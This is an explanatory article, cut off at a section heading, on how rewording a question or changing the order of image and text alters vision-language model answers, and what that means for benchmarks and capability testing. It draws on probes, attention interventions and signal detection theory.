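# How the wording of a question changes what vision-language models see, and what this means for testing their capabilities

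## How a vision-language model answers a question about an image

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and charts, and interpret medical scans. Developers compare VLMs by asking each one thousands of questions about images and counting the correct answers. This count is informative only if rewording a question without changing its meaning has little effect on the answers.

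The wording of a question sometimes decides the answer. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) showed a picture to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. When asked "Are there two monarch butterflies in the image?", the model answered "yes". When asked "Does the image show two monarch butterflies?" about the same picture, it answered "no". The difference was not due to chance, because the researchers had turned off random sampling, so the same input always gives the same output. Shifting the picture two pixels to the left while keeping the first wording also changed the answer from "yes" to "no". The probability of "yes" swung widely across different small shifts, so the model was not just close to a tie between the two answers.

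One of the two answers is wrong. Two tests that each contained only one of the questions would record opposite results, and neither test's author would know that rewording the question reverses the result. A formulation is one complete way of putting a task to a model, including the wording, the answer format, the order of image and text, and the preparation of the image. A score describes how a model performs on a particular formulation, though most readers take it as a fact about the model alone. To judge how serious this problem is, we need to know where the wording enters the process that turns an image into an answer.

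### From pixels to image tokens

Most VLMs have three parts: a vision encoder, which turns the picture into vectors (lists of numbers); a projector, which converts those vectors into a form the language model can use; and the language model. The Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives the dimensions of each part for the model in the butterfly case.

Suppose the photograph measures 1,008 by 756 pixels. The model resizes every image so that both sides are multiples of 28. It first cuts the photograph into square patches, 14 pixels on a side, which makes 72 across and 54 down, or 3,888 patches. Each patch contains 588 numbers, three colour values for each of its 196 pixels, and the model multiplies them by a learned matrix to produce a vector of 1,280 numbers. The encoder also needs to keep track of where each patch was in the image, since a list of patches doesn't include their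 positions.

The encoder then updates these vectors in 32 successive layers. Each layer adds information from other patches to every patch's vector. In 28 of the layers, this information comes only from patches in the same window, which is at most 8 by 8 patches. In the other four, it comes from the whole image. A vector that at first represented only some orange and black pixels can therefore come to carry information about the wing they belong to.

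The projector then joins the vectors of each group of four neighbouring patches end to end and passes the result through a small two-layer network. The network outputs one vector of 3,584 numbers, the same length as the vectors the language model uses for words. This turns the 3,888 patches into 972 image tokens, which are the vectors, one per patch or group of patches, through which the language model receives the image.

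The encoder and projector receive only the image, not the question, so the two butterfly questions start from the same 972 image tokens. Shifting the image by two pixels, however, changes what falls inside each patch and so can change every vector from the first step on.

Other models vary this design. Google's Gemma 3 takes an image of 896 by 896 pixels, cuts it into 4,096 patches and averages these down to 256 image tokens, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Gemma 4 lets the user set the maximum number of image tokens, from 70 to 1,120, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no vision encoder. A single matrix converts raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels, and the language model does the remaining processing of the image. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a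 model that keeps the three parts but also adds features from three depths of the encoder inside the first three layers of the language model.

Outsiders cannot check how closely the leading closed models follow any of these designs. Google DeepMind reprints a June 2026 ranking that gives the type and size of the open models but shows only dashes for these in the entry for the top closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

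### Attention, layers and the answer

The language model receives one sequence of tokens. The image tokens usually come first, followed by the tokens of the question (words or pieces of words) and then the tokens of the answer as the model produces them (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024, *What's in the Image?*). In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the sequence passes through 28 layers. In each layer, attention brings information from other tokens into every token's vector, and a small network then processes each resulting vector separately. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

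Attention is a weighted sum. From each token's hidden state the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all three of them vectors. The layer compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* to get a raw score, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds up the values in those proportions:

new information for token *i* = weight(*i*,1) × value(1) + weight(*i*,2) × value(2) + …

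The conversion, called softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, a sequence of four tokens might contain an image token from a wing, an image token from the background, the word "butterflies" and a question mark. If "butterflies" scores 2 against the wing, 0 against the background and 1 against itself, its weights are 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. The table also includes invented weights for the other tokens.

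| Token receiving information | Wing | Background | "butterflies" | "?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| "butterflies" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0 |
| "?" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

The zeros in the upper right come from causal attention, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The model sets the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero. Language models use causal attention because they learn by predicting the next token, and attending to that token would reveal the answer.

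With more than one layer, information can travel in stages. The question mark's attention weight on the wing is only 0.10, but its weight on "butterflies" is 0.55, and by the second layer the hidden state of "butterflies" already contains information from the wing. Information from the picture can therefore reach the answer directly or through the words of the question. Each layer also runs several attention computations in parallel, called heads, each with its own weights.

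In the butterfly example, if the image comes before the question, causal attention prevents the image tokens from using any information from the question. The hidden states of all 972 image tokens are therefore identical under both wordings in every layer of the language model, and the two runs first differ at the question tokens. Image tokens can use the question if it comes before the image, or if the model applies bidirectional attention to both. For example, T5Gemma 2, which *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* compares with Gemma 3, processes the image and question together in an encoder with bidirectional attention.

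The model computes each token of its answer from the hidden state at the last position in the sequence. A final matrix, called the unembedding matrix, turns this hidden state into one score for each entry in the vocabulary (151,646 entries in Qwen2.5-VL-7B), and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With sampling off, the model outputs the most probable token, here "yes" or "no", appends it to the sequence and repeats the process for the next token. The hidden states of the image and question stay fixed as the model adds tokens. Gemma 4 can also write out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and its final answer then draws on those reasoning tokens as well.

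### Tools for looking inside

Anyone with a model's weights can record and change all these numbers. Research on how VLMs use images relies mostly on four tools.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a fact from a model's hidden states. A researcher might collect the hidden states from layer 15 for a few thousand pictures, train the probe to separate pictures with two butterflies from the rest, then test it on new pictures.

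An attention map shows the attention weights from the answer's position to each image token, laid over the picture so that heavily weighted regions stand out. Every layer and head has its own weights, so the researcher has to combine them. *Tinted Frames* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses attention rollout, which multiplies the layers' weight matrices together and so counts indirect routes through other tokens as well as the direct one.

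The logit lens treats a hidden state from the middle of the model as if it were the model's output. The researcher applies the unembedding matrix to a token's hidden state and looks at which vocabulary entries score highest. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) applies the logit lens to image tokens to find which words each region of a picture decodes to.

In an intervention, researchers alter the model's computation and observe how the answer changes. Kaduri and colleagues cut connections with attention knockout, which sets chosen cells of the score table to minus infinity, for instance all those through which the answer draws directly on the image. Fan and colleagues strengthened attention to the image by scaling up the weights on image tokens and shrinking the others so that the total stayed at one. Interventions are the only one of the four tools that can show that a pattern inside the model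 affects its output.

All four need access to the weights or internal states, which is why the evidence on mechanisms comes mostly from open models.

### Questions about images as a test

Visual question answering (VQA) is the standard test of a VLM. A benchmark is a set of items, each with an image, a question and a reference answer, and the model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the reference. The same item can appear in three question formats. The example adapts one from Fan and colleagues.

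| Question format | Example | Correct answer | Score from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | What color is the helmet in the middle? | light blue | near 0% |
| Yes/no | Is the helmet in the middle light blue? | yes | 50% |
| Multiple choice | What color is the helmet in the middle? A: light blue, B: red, C: yellow, D: green | A | 25% |

A question converted from one format to another should still be about the same object. If "What color is the cake?" becomes "Is the candy purple?", a different answer doesn't show that the format had an effect.

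The different chance scores in the last column make raw scores hard to compare across formats. A hypothetical model that can work out 40% of the answers from the picture and guesses at random on the rest would score, on average, about 40% on open-ended questions, 55% with four options and 70% on yes/no questions. Benchmark designers can reduce the effect of luck by adding options. MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions from 30 academic subjects, went from four options to ten, which cuts the chance score to 10% and the hypothetical model's average score to 46%.

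When correct answers are unevenly distributed, a model can beat random guessing without seeing the image by always giving the most common answer. This strategy scores 40.7% on one benchmark of pathology slides, according to *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026). NaturalBench, which Rosenfeld and colleagues used, guards against this by pairing every question with two images that have different answers, so a model that ignores the image gets one of the two wrong. The chance score on open-ended questions is near zero only on average, because guessing "white" for a color or "two" for a count will sometimes be right.

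Evaluators also grade answers in different ways. For yes/no questions, a program compares the model's answer with the reference answer, usually ignoring capitalization and full stops. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can ask the model to name a letter and have a program look for it in the output. Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025), in *Promptception*, checked such a program by hand on the output of two models and found that it picked the letter a human reader would have picked in more than 99% of cases. Instead of asking for a letter, the evaluator can compute the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt and count the most probable option as the answer. The model then doesn't lose points for failing to follow formatting instructions.

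Open-ended answers are the hardest to grade, because "jacket" may or may not deserve credit when the reference answer is "coat". Exact matching takes little compute but is strict. Another language model can instead judge whether the two answers agree, which is more lenient but adds the judge's own errors. Ismithdeen and colleagues give this difficulty as the reason recent benchmarks so often use multiple choice.

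### Tests for dangerous capabilities

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give someone real help with tasks such as making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. They include images when the task involves things like laboratory photographs or diagrams. Developers and government institutes use the results to decide whether a model can go on general release and which safeguards it needs. A clumsy question that lowers every model's score by a few points does little harm in an ordinary ranking, but in a safety evaluation, underestimating a model can lead to its release without safeguards it should have had. A user with bad intentions can then reword a question as many times as it takes. Evaluators therefore need to know the model's capability, meaning what it can do under the best formulation and support allowed within a stated budget. Lucky guesses aside,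 testing with one fixed wording gives only a lower bound on that capability.

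## Three things "the model sees it" can mean

When a model miscounts a dog's legs, the error can arise at any stage between the pixels and the answer, and a better question can fix only some of these errors. We therefore distinguish encoding, access and report. A visual fact is encoded if it is present in the model's internal states, whether or not it affects the answer. An encoded fact is accessed if the model uses it to compute the answer. The report is the answer the model gives.

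### A dog with five legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing 68 five-legged mammals and 23 three-legged birds. They then asked five leading models of 2025 to count the legs: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five answered every question about unaltered pictures correctly, but on the altered animals they were right only 2.12% of the time on average. Across the whole test, which also includes altered logos, flags and game boards, about three quarters of all answers were the ones that fit the familiar, unaltered version. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which the researchers tested later, failed in much the same way.

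The researchers also trained a linear probe on the output of vision encoders. A linear probe only computes weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state. This one got the leg count right 95.26% of the time. The figure must come from open encoders, since the five models above are closed.

A picture of a five-legged dog can lead to an answer in at least five ways:

| Encoding | Access | Report | What happens |
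|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | "four" | The fifth leg covers so few pixels that no trace of it remains in the hidden states. |
| yes | no | "four" | A probe finds five legs in the hidden states, but erasing that information would not change the probability of any answer. |
| yes | yes | "four" | The fifth leg raises the probability of "five" from 1% to 30%, but "four" still has 60%. |
| yes | yes | "five" | The fifth leg decides the answer. |
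| no | no | "five" | The model guesses, and the guess happens to be right. |

A model that has not encoded a dog's legs will rarely be right about a five-legged dog, but it can easily be right about an ordinary one, because "four" is correct for nearly every dog. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, measured how many benchmark answers are of this second kind. They blurred the pictures of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until nobody could make out the outlines of objects, and asked three open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B) the benchmark questions. Depending on the model, 29% to 48% of the answers stayed the same at every step. On RePOPE, a benchmark about which objects a picture contains, overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 56.8% under the strongest blur, but 93.3% of the answers that never changed were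 correct. The unchanged answers do not depend on the detail that the blur removed, though some may still depend on the picture, because blur leaves the main colors and the layout in place.

### Facts that probes find behind wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the true count inside the models when the answer was wrong. They used altered pictures from Vo and colleagues' test with correct answers from 1 to 9. At every layer of the language model, they trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the count from the hidden state of the prompt's last token. Among the cases where a Qwen model wrongly gave the familiar count, the probe gave the true count a probability above one half at some middle layer in 49.8% for the 3B model and 62.5% for the 7B model. In later layers, the familiar count became more probable. In the remaining errors, the true count never reached that probability,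 so weak encoding may still explain them.

A geometry task gives a similar result. *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion* (Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues, 2026) showed models a short sloping line on the left of a picture and a column of 11 dots on the right, and asked which dot the line would hit if extended. The correct answer is the top dot. People tend to pick a lower one, on average between the fourth and the fifth, and VLMs also tend to pick a lower one. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, linear probes trained on 68 variants of the picture recovered the line's angle with an average error of 2.23 degrees from the vision encoder and 2.43 degrees from the projector's output. A probe for the target dot was off by 0.71 dots on average, while the model's own answers were off by 4.22 dots when it counted from the top and 5.60 when it counted from the bottom.

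The logit lens seemed to show where the correct answer got lost. "1" became the most probable digit around layers 35 to 45 of 64, and later layers replaced it with digits around "5". This part of the evidence is weaker because the researchers used only one picture, whose correct answer is 1. "1" may become more probable in the middle layers because it is a common number, not because of the line. Watanabe and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with a target in the middle of the column.

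Neither study compares the model's errors with its successes. If weak encoding caused the errors, the fact should be harder to find in the hidden states when the answer is wrong. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ten open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using 493 pictures of objects in the wrong color, such as a blue banana. Depending on the model, it picked the color in the picture over the object's usual color in 58% to 96% of cases.

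They measured encoding in two ways. The first was the distance between a model's hidden states for the blue banana and for a yellow one. In every model, the average distance was similar for wrong and right answers, with ratios between 0.81 and 1.20. Using the distance to predict whether an answer would be right gave an AUC of 0.528. The AUC is the chance that a measure ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The second measure was a linear probe for the color. Its AUC was above 0.86 a tenth of the way through the language model and above 0.99 by the middle, and its confidence was about the same whether the model went on to answer "blue" or "yellow".

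The researchers add that the gap between the two colors' final scores predicts a model's success rate well, but this is true almost by definition, since the model outputs whichever answer scores higher. The similarity of the encoding in right and wrong answers is more informative, though color is an easy attribute and the result may not extend to counts or angles.

In *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026) compared the count a model encodes with the count it is about to give. They showed pictures of one to nine objects to four open models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and trained pairs of probes on the same hidden states. One probe in each pair predicted the true count, and the other predicted the model's answer. Probes for the true count reached their best accuracy in earlier layers than probes for the answer. The two kinds of probe also relied on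 different directions in hidden-state space, which were nearly perpendicular for the nonlinear probes. A model can therefore encode two counts at once, one based on the picture and one that matches its answer.

Attention maps provide similar evidence. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used questions for which human annotators had marked the part of the picture that contains the answer. In models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, the deeper layers gave the marked region more attention than the rest of the picture, even when the answer was wrong. An attention weight shows where a layer draws information from but not which information it takes, so a model could attend to all five legs and still not extract their number. When Liu and colleagues used the model's own attention to highlight the region in the picture and asked again, accuracy rose in all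 four families. For at least some of the wrong answers, then, the models had information that they could use when the input was presented differently.

### Whether the model can use what a probe finds

One objection is that the probe, rather than the model, may be working out the answer. A researcher trains the probe on labelled examples, which the model never had for this purpose. A powerful enough classifier could count the legs from the raw pixels, which contain that information just as the hidden states do. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (Dai, Wang and Xie, 2026) raises this point about its own probes, which may exploit information that the model does not successfully use when generating an answer.

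Researchers partly address this problem by keeping probes simple and running control tasks with random labels, which a probe can only learn by memorizing. According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), such controls still do not show that a model relies on the information. To show that, researchers have to remove the information and see whether performance drops. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), for example, a probe could tell spatial problems from logical ones at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images, but interventions had an effect only in one part of the network.

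Probes can also miss information that is present. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability* (2026) reports that linear probes had trouble identifying objects from the vision encoder outputs of two models, Molmo and mPLUG-Owl, but succeeded on the projector outputs. Since the projector works only from the encoder's output, that output must have contained the information in a form that a linear probe could not read.

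Interventions on hidden states test access more directly. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the normal picture from each of 197 pairs of normal and altered pictures. At a single layer, they replaced the hidden state of the last prompt token with the state from the altered picture. They then measured the change in the margin, the score of the altered picture's count minus the score of the familiar count. The swap had almost no effect up to about layer 20. The change in the margin jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 at layer 27 of 36, with nearly all of the increase coming from the attention step, and reached 0.301 at the last layer.

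This supports the objection for the count that the probe found in the middle layers. Putting a state that contains the altered count into that position had very little effect, so the answer does not depend much on what that position holds at that depth. But the final figure, 0.301, is also the average difference that the alteration makes when the model runs normally, because the last layer's state at this position fixes the output. After softmax, that difference multiplies the odds of the true count against the familiar one by about 1.35. The model therefore has some access to the true count, but far too little to change most answers. It counted correctly in 138 of the normal pictures and in 6 of the altered ones. Rewording the question as "Count the legs of this animal" produced the same failure.

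The answer depends mostly on information in the image tokens. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues ran nine of their models on the blue banana and inserted hidden states from a run on the yellow one. Replacing only the last token's state switched the answer from the picture's color to the usual one in at most 1% of cases, while replacing the states of all tokens at a chosen middle layer switched it in 60% to 84%. Replacing only the image tokens' states had nearly the same effect in most models, and replacing only the text tokens' states had almost none.

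This shows that the models use the color in their image tokens when they answer correctly, but it shows less about their errors. The inserted states always came from the yellow banana, so they could only push the answer towards "yellow". The researchers' finding that no answer moved the other way therefore follows from the design. The more relevant test is whether strengthening the visual information a model already has corrects wrong answers. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues computed the average difference between hidden states for altered and normal pictures and added it to the states of new pictures. This method and a more selective variant raised accuracy in three models by only 1.4 to 3.8 percentage points.

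El-Shangiti and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with InternVL2-1B. They pushed its hidden states along a direction taken from the probe for the true count, and accuracy on one set of pictures rose from about 27% to 46%. Random pushes of the same size did not help. But they used each picture's true count to build its direction, so the intervention gave the model the answer. The result shows that the output responds to this direction, but not whether the model could have found the count unaided.

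Another method does not need the true count. When a probe predicted from the hidden states that the model's first answer was wrong, a second prompt told the model so and asked for the correct count. InternVL2-4B's accuracy on one set of pictures rose from 34.6% to 50.2%. Asking again about the same number of randomly chosen pictures gave 45.7%, and asking again about every picture gave 50.9%, so most of the gain came from the second question rather than from the probe's selection of pictures. Part of the gain may come from elimination, because telling a model that its first answer is wrong removes one of nine options.

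Interventions also show how late in the computation new information can still change the answer. Dai and colleagues gave models a grid of cards with prices, weights and other attributes and asked for a set that met several conditions. They then changed one card so that it looked attractive but did not fit, and kept 99 cases that Qwen2.5-VL-3B solved before the change and failed after it. Replacing all the prompt's hidden states at the first layer with those from the unchanged grid restored 96% of the correct answers, as expected, since this amounts to showing the model the original picture. The replacement still restored 88% at layer 24 but only 3% at layer 27. Zhou and colleagues found their jump at about the same depth in the same model. Both results are consistent with attention carrying the needed information to the position that produces the answer by about layer 27, after which changes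 at other positions have little effect.

The newest models in this group behave similarly. Xu, Tiwari and Zhang (2026), in *From Perception to Integration*, tested two Qwen3.5 and two Gemma 4 models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on colors, quantities, positions and partly hidden shapes. They swapped the image tokens' states between pictures with different answers. In early and middle layers, this moved the scores towards the other picture's answer more often than a control swap did. At the last layer they tested, the swap no longer had this effect consistently, although probes could still read some of the facts there. Facts can stay in the hidden states after the model has finished using them, so finding one with a probe in a late layer is little evidence of access.

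Erasing a fact is informative only if the model could use it in the first place. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-8B about diagrams of circles and other shapes joined by arrows. Where a probe had done better than chance, they overwrote the hidden states with an average state. Accuracy on the shapes fell by up to 56 percentage points more than when they overwrote random positions. Accuracy on the direction of an arrow hardly changed, but it had started at only 53.9%, against 50% for guessing, so it had almost no room to fall. The probe could read the direction, but the experiment cannot show whether the model used it.

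Three conclusions hold despite the objection. Vision encoders retain many details that models get wrong in their answers, the contents of the image tokens determine many of the correct answers, and in the tests with miscolored objects, wrong answers are not associated with weaker encoding. The probe studies do not establish that a model that gave a particular wrong answer could have used the correct information. The best evidence that it could is a correct answer from the same model when the question is reworded, provided the new wording doesn't give the answer away.

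Such formulations exist for some facts. When Vo and colleagues removed the background from their altered pictures, average accuracy across the test rose from 17% to 38%, though removing the background also makes the objects easier to find. Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little. For the sloping line, Watanabe and colleagues found only one wording that worked, and it disclosed the correct dot. They told Qwen2.5-VL-32B that the picture was an illusion, told it to ignore prior knowledge, made it reason step by step and tried 390 different preambles, but the average answer stayed near the middle of the column. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 Instant and Gemini 3.5 Flash the original question in May 2026, all three made the same kind of error. Nobody outside the companies can say whether the correct angle is present inside those models, and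 none of the studies covers the leading closed models of late 2026.

Access also depends on the task. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-3-27B read every attribute correctly when shown one card at a time, but it chose a valid set from eight cards only 19.75% of the time. When given the same facts as text, it chose a valid set 33.5% of the time. Much of the difficulty lies in combining the facts, though an evaluator who saw only the 19.75% might blame the model's vision.

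### Better discrimination or a readier "yes"

Most evaluators cannot look inside a model, so they must rely on its answers, and yes/no answers can be ambiguous. If a new wording makes a model detect more of the five-legged dogs, the model may have become better at telling five legs from four, or it may simply say "yes" more often. Evaluators can separate these two effects using signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study human observers.

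The theory assumes that each picture produces some amount of evidence for "yes", and that the observer answers "yes" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence varies from picture to picture, so it forms one bell curve for five-legged dogs and another for four-legged dogs. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centers.

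An evaluator can compute both from two rates. The hit rate is the share of five-legged dogs for which the model correctly says "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of four-legged dogs for which it wrongly says "yes". The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. Put the midpoint at zero, so that the curves are centered at d′/2 and −d′/2, and the threshold at c. If both curves have the same spread, then

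z(hits) = d′/2 − c and z(false alarms) = −d′/2 − c.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′, and adding them gives −2c. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to language models' decisions about when to act, uses the resulting formulas:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d′ of zero means the model does not distinguish the two kinds of picture. A negative c means it leans towards "yes", and a positive c means it leans towards "no".

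The following example uses invented results for three wordings, with equal numbers of five-legged and four-legged dogs.

| Wording | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "This dog has five legs, right?" | 90% | 40% | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| B: "Are you certain that this dog has five legs?" | 69% | 16% | 76.5% | 1.49 | 0.25 |
| C: "Look at each leg in turn. Does this dog have five?" | 90% | 16% | 87% | 2.28 | −0.14 |

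Wordings A and B differ in bias, but d′ is almost the same for both. An evaluator who counted only hits would wrongly conclude that the model sees much better under A. Only wording C improves discrimination, because it combines A's high hit rate with B's low false-alarm rate.

A higher d′ could come from better encoding or better access. But if the image comes before the question, causal attention keeps the image tokens the same under all three wordings, so the improvement has to come from access.

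The formulas don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026), which asks VLMs whether two photographs show the same individual animal, avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to the total, so 100 hits out of 100 become 100.5 out of 101.

Some models have a strong bias towards "yes". Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model from 2023, on HallusionBench, SugarCrepe and Winoground, three benchmarks in which "yes" is correct about half the time. The model said "yes" to more than 90% of the questions on each. Since about half the correct answers were "no", its false-alarm rate must have been above 80%.

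The share of "yes" answers is a poor measure of discrimination. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model with 90% hits and 90% false alarms answers "yes" 90% of the time, and so does a model with 99% hits and 81% false alarms, but the first has a d′ of 0 and the second a d′ of about 1.4. *HallusionBench* (2023) defines a bias score as the share of "yes" answers minus the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes". Both models would score 0.4.

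Chan and colleagues traced part of the bias to attention. In the last eight of the model's 32 layers, they took all the attention from the tokens before the image (a start marker and general instructions) and divided it between the image and the question. The model then said "yes" less often. On Winoground, where each pair of questions has one whose answer is "yes" and one whose answer is "no", the share of pairs with both answers correct more than doubled.

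That gain could come from a shift in bias alone, without better vision. A hypothetical model with a d′ of 1 and a c of −1.5 has 98% hits and 84% false alarms, so it answers "yes" 91% of the time. If its two answers in a pair are independent, it gets both right in about 16% of pairs. Moving c to zero without changing d′ raises this to 48%. Evaluators would need the hit and false-alarm rates before and after the intervention to know how much of the gain came from discrimination.

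The same analysis changes the reading of a result from Vo and colleagues, who asked their five closed models yes/no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" The models said "yes" to all the original pictures, correctly, and to about 75% of the altered ones. Vo and colleagues conclude that the models cannot distinguish the two, but if that were so, the models would say "yes" equally often to both. If the perfect score is corrected on the assumption that there were 100 originals, d′ is about 1.9 and c about −1.6, which means fair discrimination and a very strong bias toward "yes". This d′ is only rough, because the rates are averages over several models and subjects. It also depends on the assumed number of originals, and with 20 it would be 1.3.

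The bias in this case could come from a preference for "yes" or from a bias towards the familiar count, because "yes" is also the familiar answer. Asking "Is this an animal with 5 legs?" about the same pictures would distinguish the two, because a preference for "yes" would produce "yes" again, while a bias towards the familiar count would produce "no". The familiar count clearly has some effect independent of any preference for "yes", since the models also gave it when they had to name a number. *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026) also reports that VLMs tend to find a well-known optical illusion in pictures altered to break it, whether they answer "yes" or pick the matching option in a multiple-choice question.

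Results on Vo and colleagues' illusion pictures show a true lack of discrimination. Half of the pictures were altered to reverse the correct answer. The five models averaged 50.9% accuracy overall and 23.7% on the altered half, which implies about 78% on the originals. They therefore gave the familiar answer to about 78% of the originals and 76% of the altered pictures, so d′ is about 0.06 if the familiar answer counts as "yes". If a new wording only made the models less ready to give the familiar answer, they would lose about as much accuracy on the originals as they gained on the altered pictures.

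## Whether the question comes before or after the image

Most of the open models that researchers have tested are less accurate when the question comes before the image than when it comes after, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points. This may be surprising, since a person who knows the question can look for the relevant details. The explanation depends on which tokens can influence which under each order.

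### Why a later question cannot change the image tokens

Number the tokens in the order in which they enter the language model, and let h(*i*, *l*) be the hidden state of token *i* after layer *l*. The next layer computes

h(*i*, *l* + 1) = F[h(1, *l*), h(2, *l*), …, h(*i*, *l*)]

where F stands for everything the layer does. Because of causal attention, the list stops at token *i*.

Suppose tokens 1 to *m* are the image and the question starts at token *m* + 1. Each layer then computes the image tokens' new states only from the previous states of tokens 1 to *m*, and their initial states come only from the picture. The question therefore cannot affect the image tokens' states at any layer.

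If the question comes first, the image tokens follow it in the sequence, so the question can change every image token from the first layer on. But the image can no longer change the question tokens, because they come before it.

*Ask Twice, Look Twice* confirms this for Qwen3-VL-8B using a photograph of a living room with football on the television and a sleeping cat. The researchers asked "What sport is on TV?" and "What is the cat doing?" and compared the image tokens from the two runs by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was 1.000 at every layer when the image came first, but fell to 0.825 by the last layer when the question came first.

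Gemma 3 lets the tokens of an image attend to each other in both directions, which strict causal attention does not allow. These tokens still cannot attend to text that follows the image, so the conclusion also holds for Gemma 3.

### Other routes from the question to the image

The derivation assumes that the vision encoder receives no text and that image tokens cannot attend to later text. Some designs violate one of these assumptions.

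In *Question Aware Vision Transformer for Multimodal Reasoning*, Ganz, Kittenplon and colleagues (2024) feed the question into the encoder itself. Their method, QA-ViT, turns the question into vectors and appends them to the sequence of patches in the encoder's top layers, so that each patch can attend to the words as well as to other patches. The encoder's original weights stay fixed. New weights process the result and pass it on through a gate that starts at zero, so training begins with an unchanged encoder.

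The researchers trained models with and without QA-ViT on the same data. On VQAv2, a benchmark of everyday questions about photographs, QA-ViT added 5.2 points with the smallest of three language models, 2.0 with the middle one and 0.8 with the largest. A stronger language model can apparently extract most of the necessary information from visual features computed without the question.

*iGVLM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets the question act on every layer of the image encoder. A text encoder condenses the question into one vector, which determines how much each layer scales and shifts its features. A second copy of the image encoder runs without the question, and the model adds the two outputs. On MMStar, a benchmark of questions that require the picture, this raised the score of a model with a 7-billion-parameter language model from 30.3% to 34.7%, while QA-ViT raised it to 31.5%.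 In a 13-billion-parameter version, the question-dependent features helped only when added to those computed without the question. Removing the copy that ran without the question lowered the score from 36.4% to 27.3%, below the ordinary model's 32.8%.

The question can also enter between the encoder and the language model. Some VLMs have a query module there, a small transformer with a fixed set of learned vectors that collect information from the patches. According to Ganz and colleagues, InstructBLIP gives this module the instruction as well, so the question can affect what it collects. But the module gets image information only from the encoder's output, so it cannot recover details the encoder has dropped. Another model, Pix2Struct, prints the question as a header on the picture, so the encoder receives it as pixels.

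Cross-attention is a more general way to connect text and images. It takes queries from one sequence and keys and values from another. Only the sequence that supplies the queries changes. If the text supplies them, visual information is added to the text vectors and the image vectors stay the same. The question can alter the image vectors only when those vectors supply the queries. Liu, Li and colleagues tried this second arrangement in place of scaling and shifting, and the 7-billion-parameter model scored 33.0% on MMStar.

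The last route is to relax causal attention. In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) let LLaVA's image tokens attend to later text, although the model had been trained with ordinary causal attention. Accuracy rose from 32.0% to 38.5% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs, but only from 22.5% to 23.0% on OCR-VQA, a similar benchmark. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (Liu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers let image tokens attend to later text during fine-tuning.

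Developers have not published these details for the leading closed models, so outsiders cannot tell whether a question placed after an image can change how those models process it.

### Lower scores with the question first

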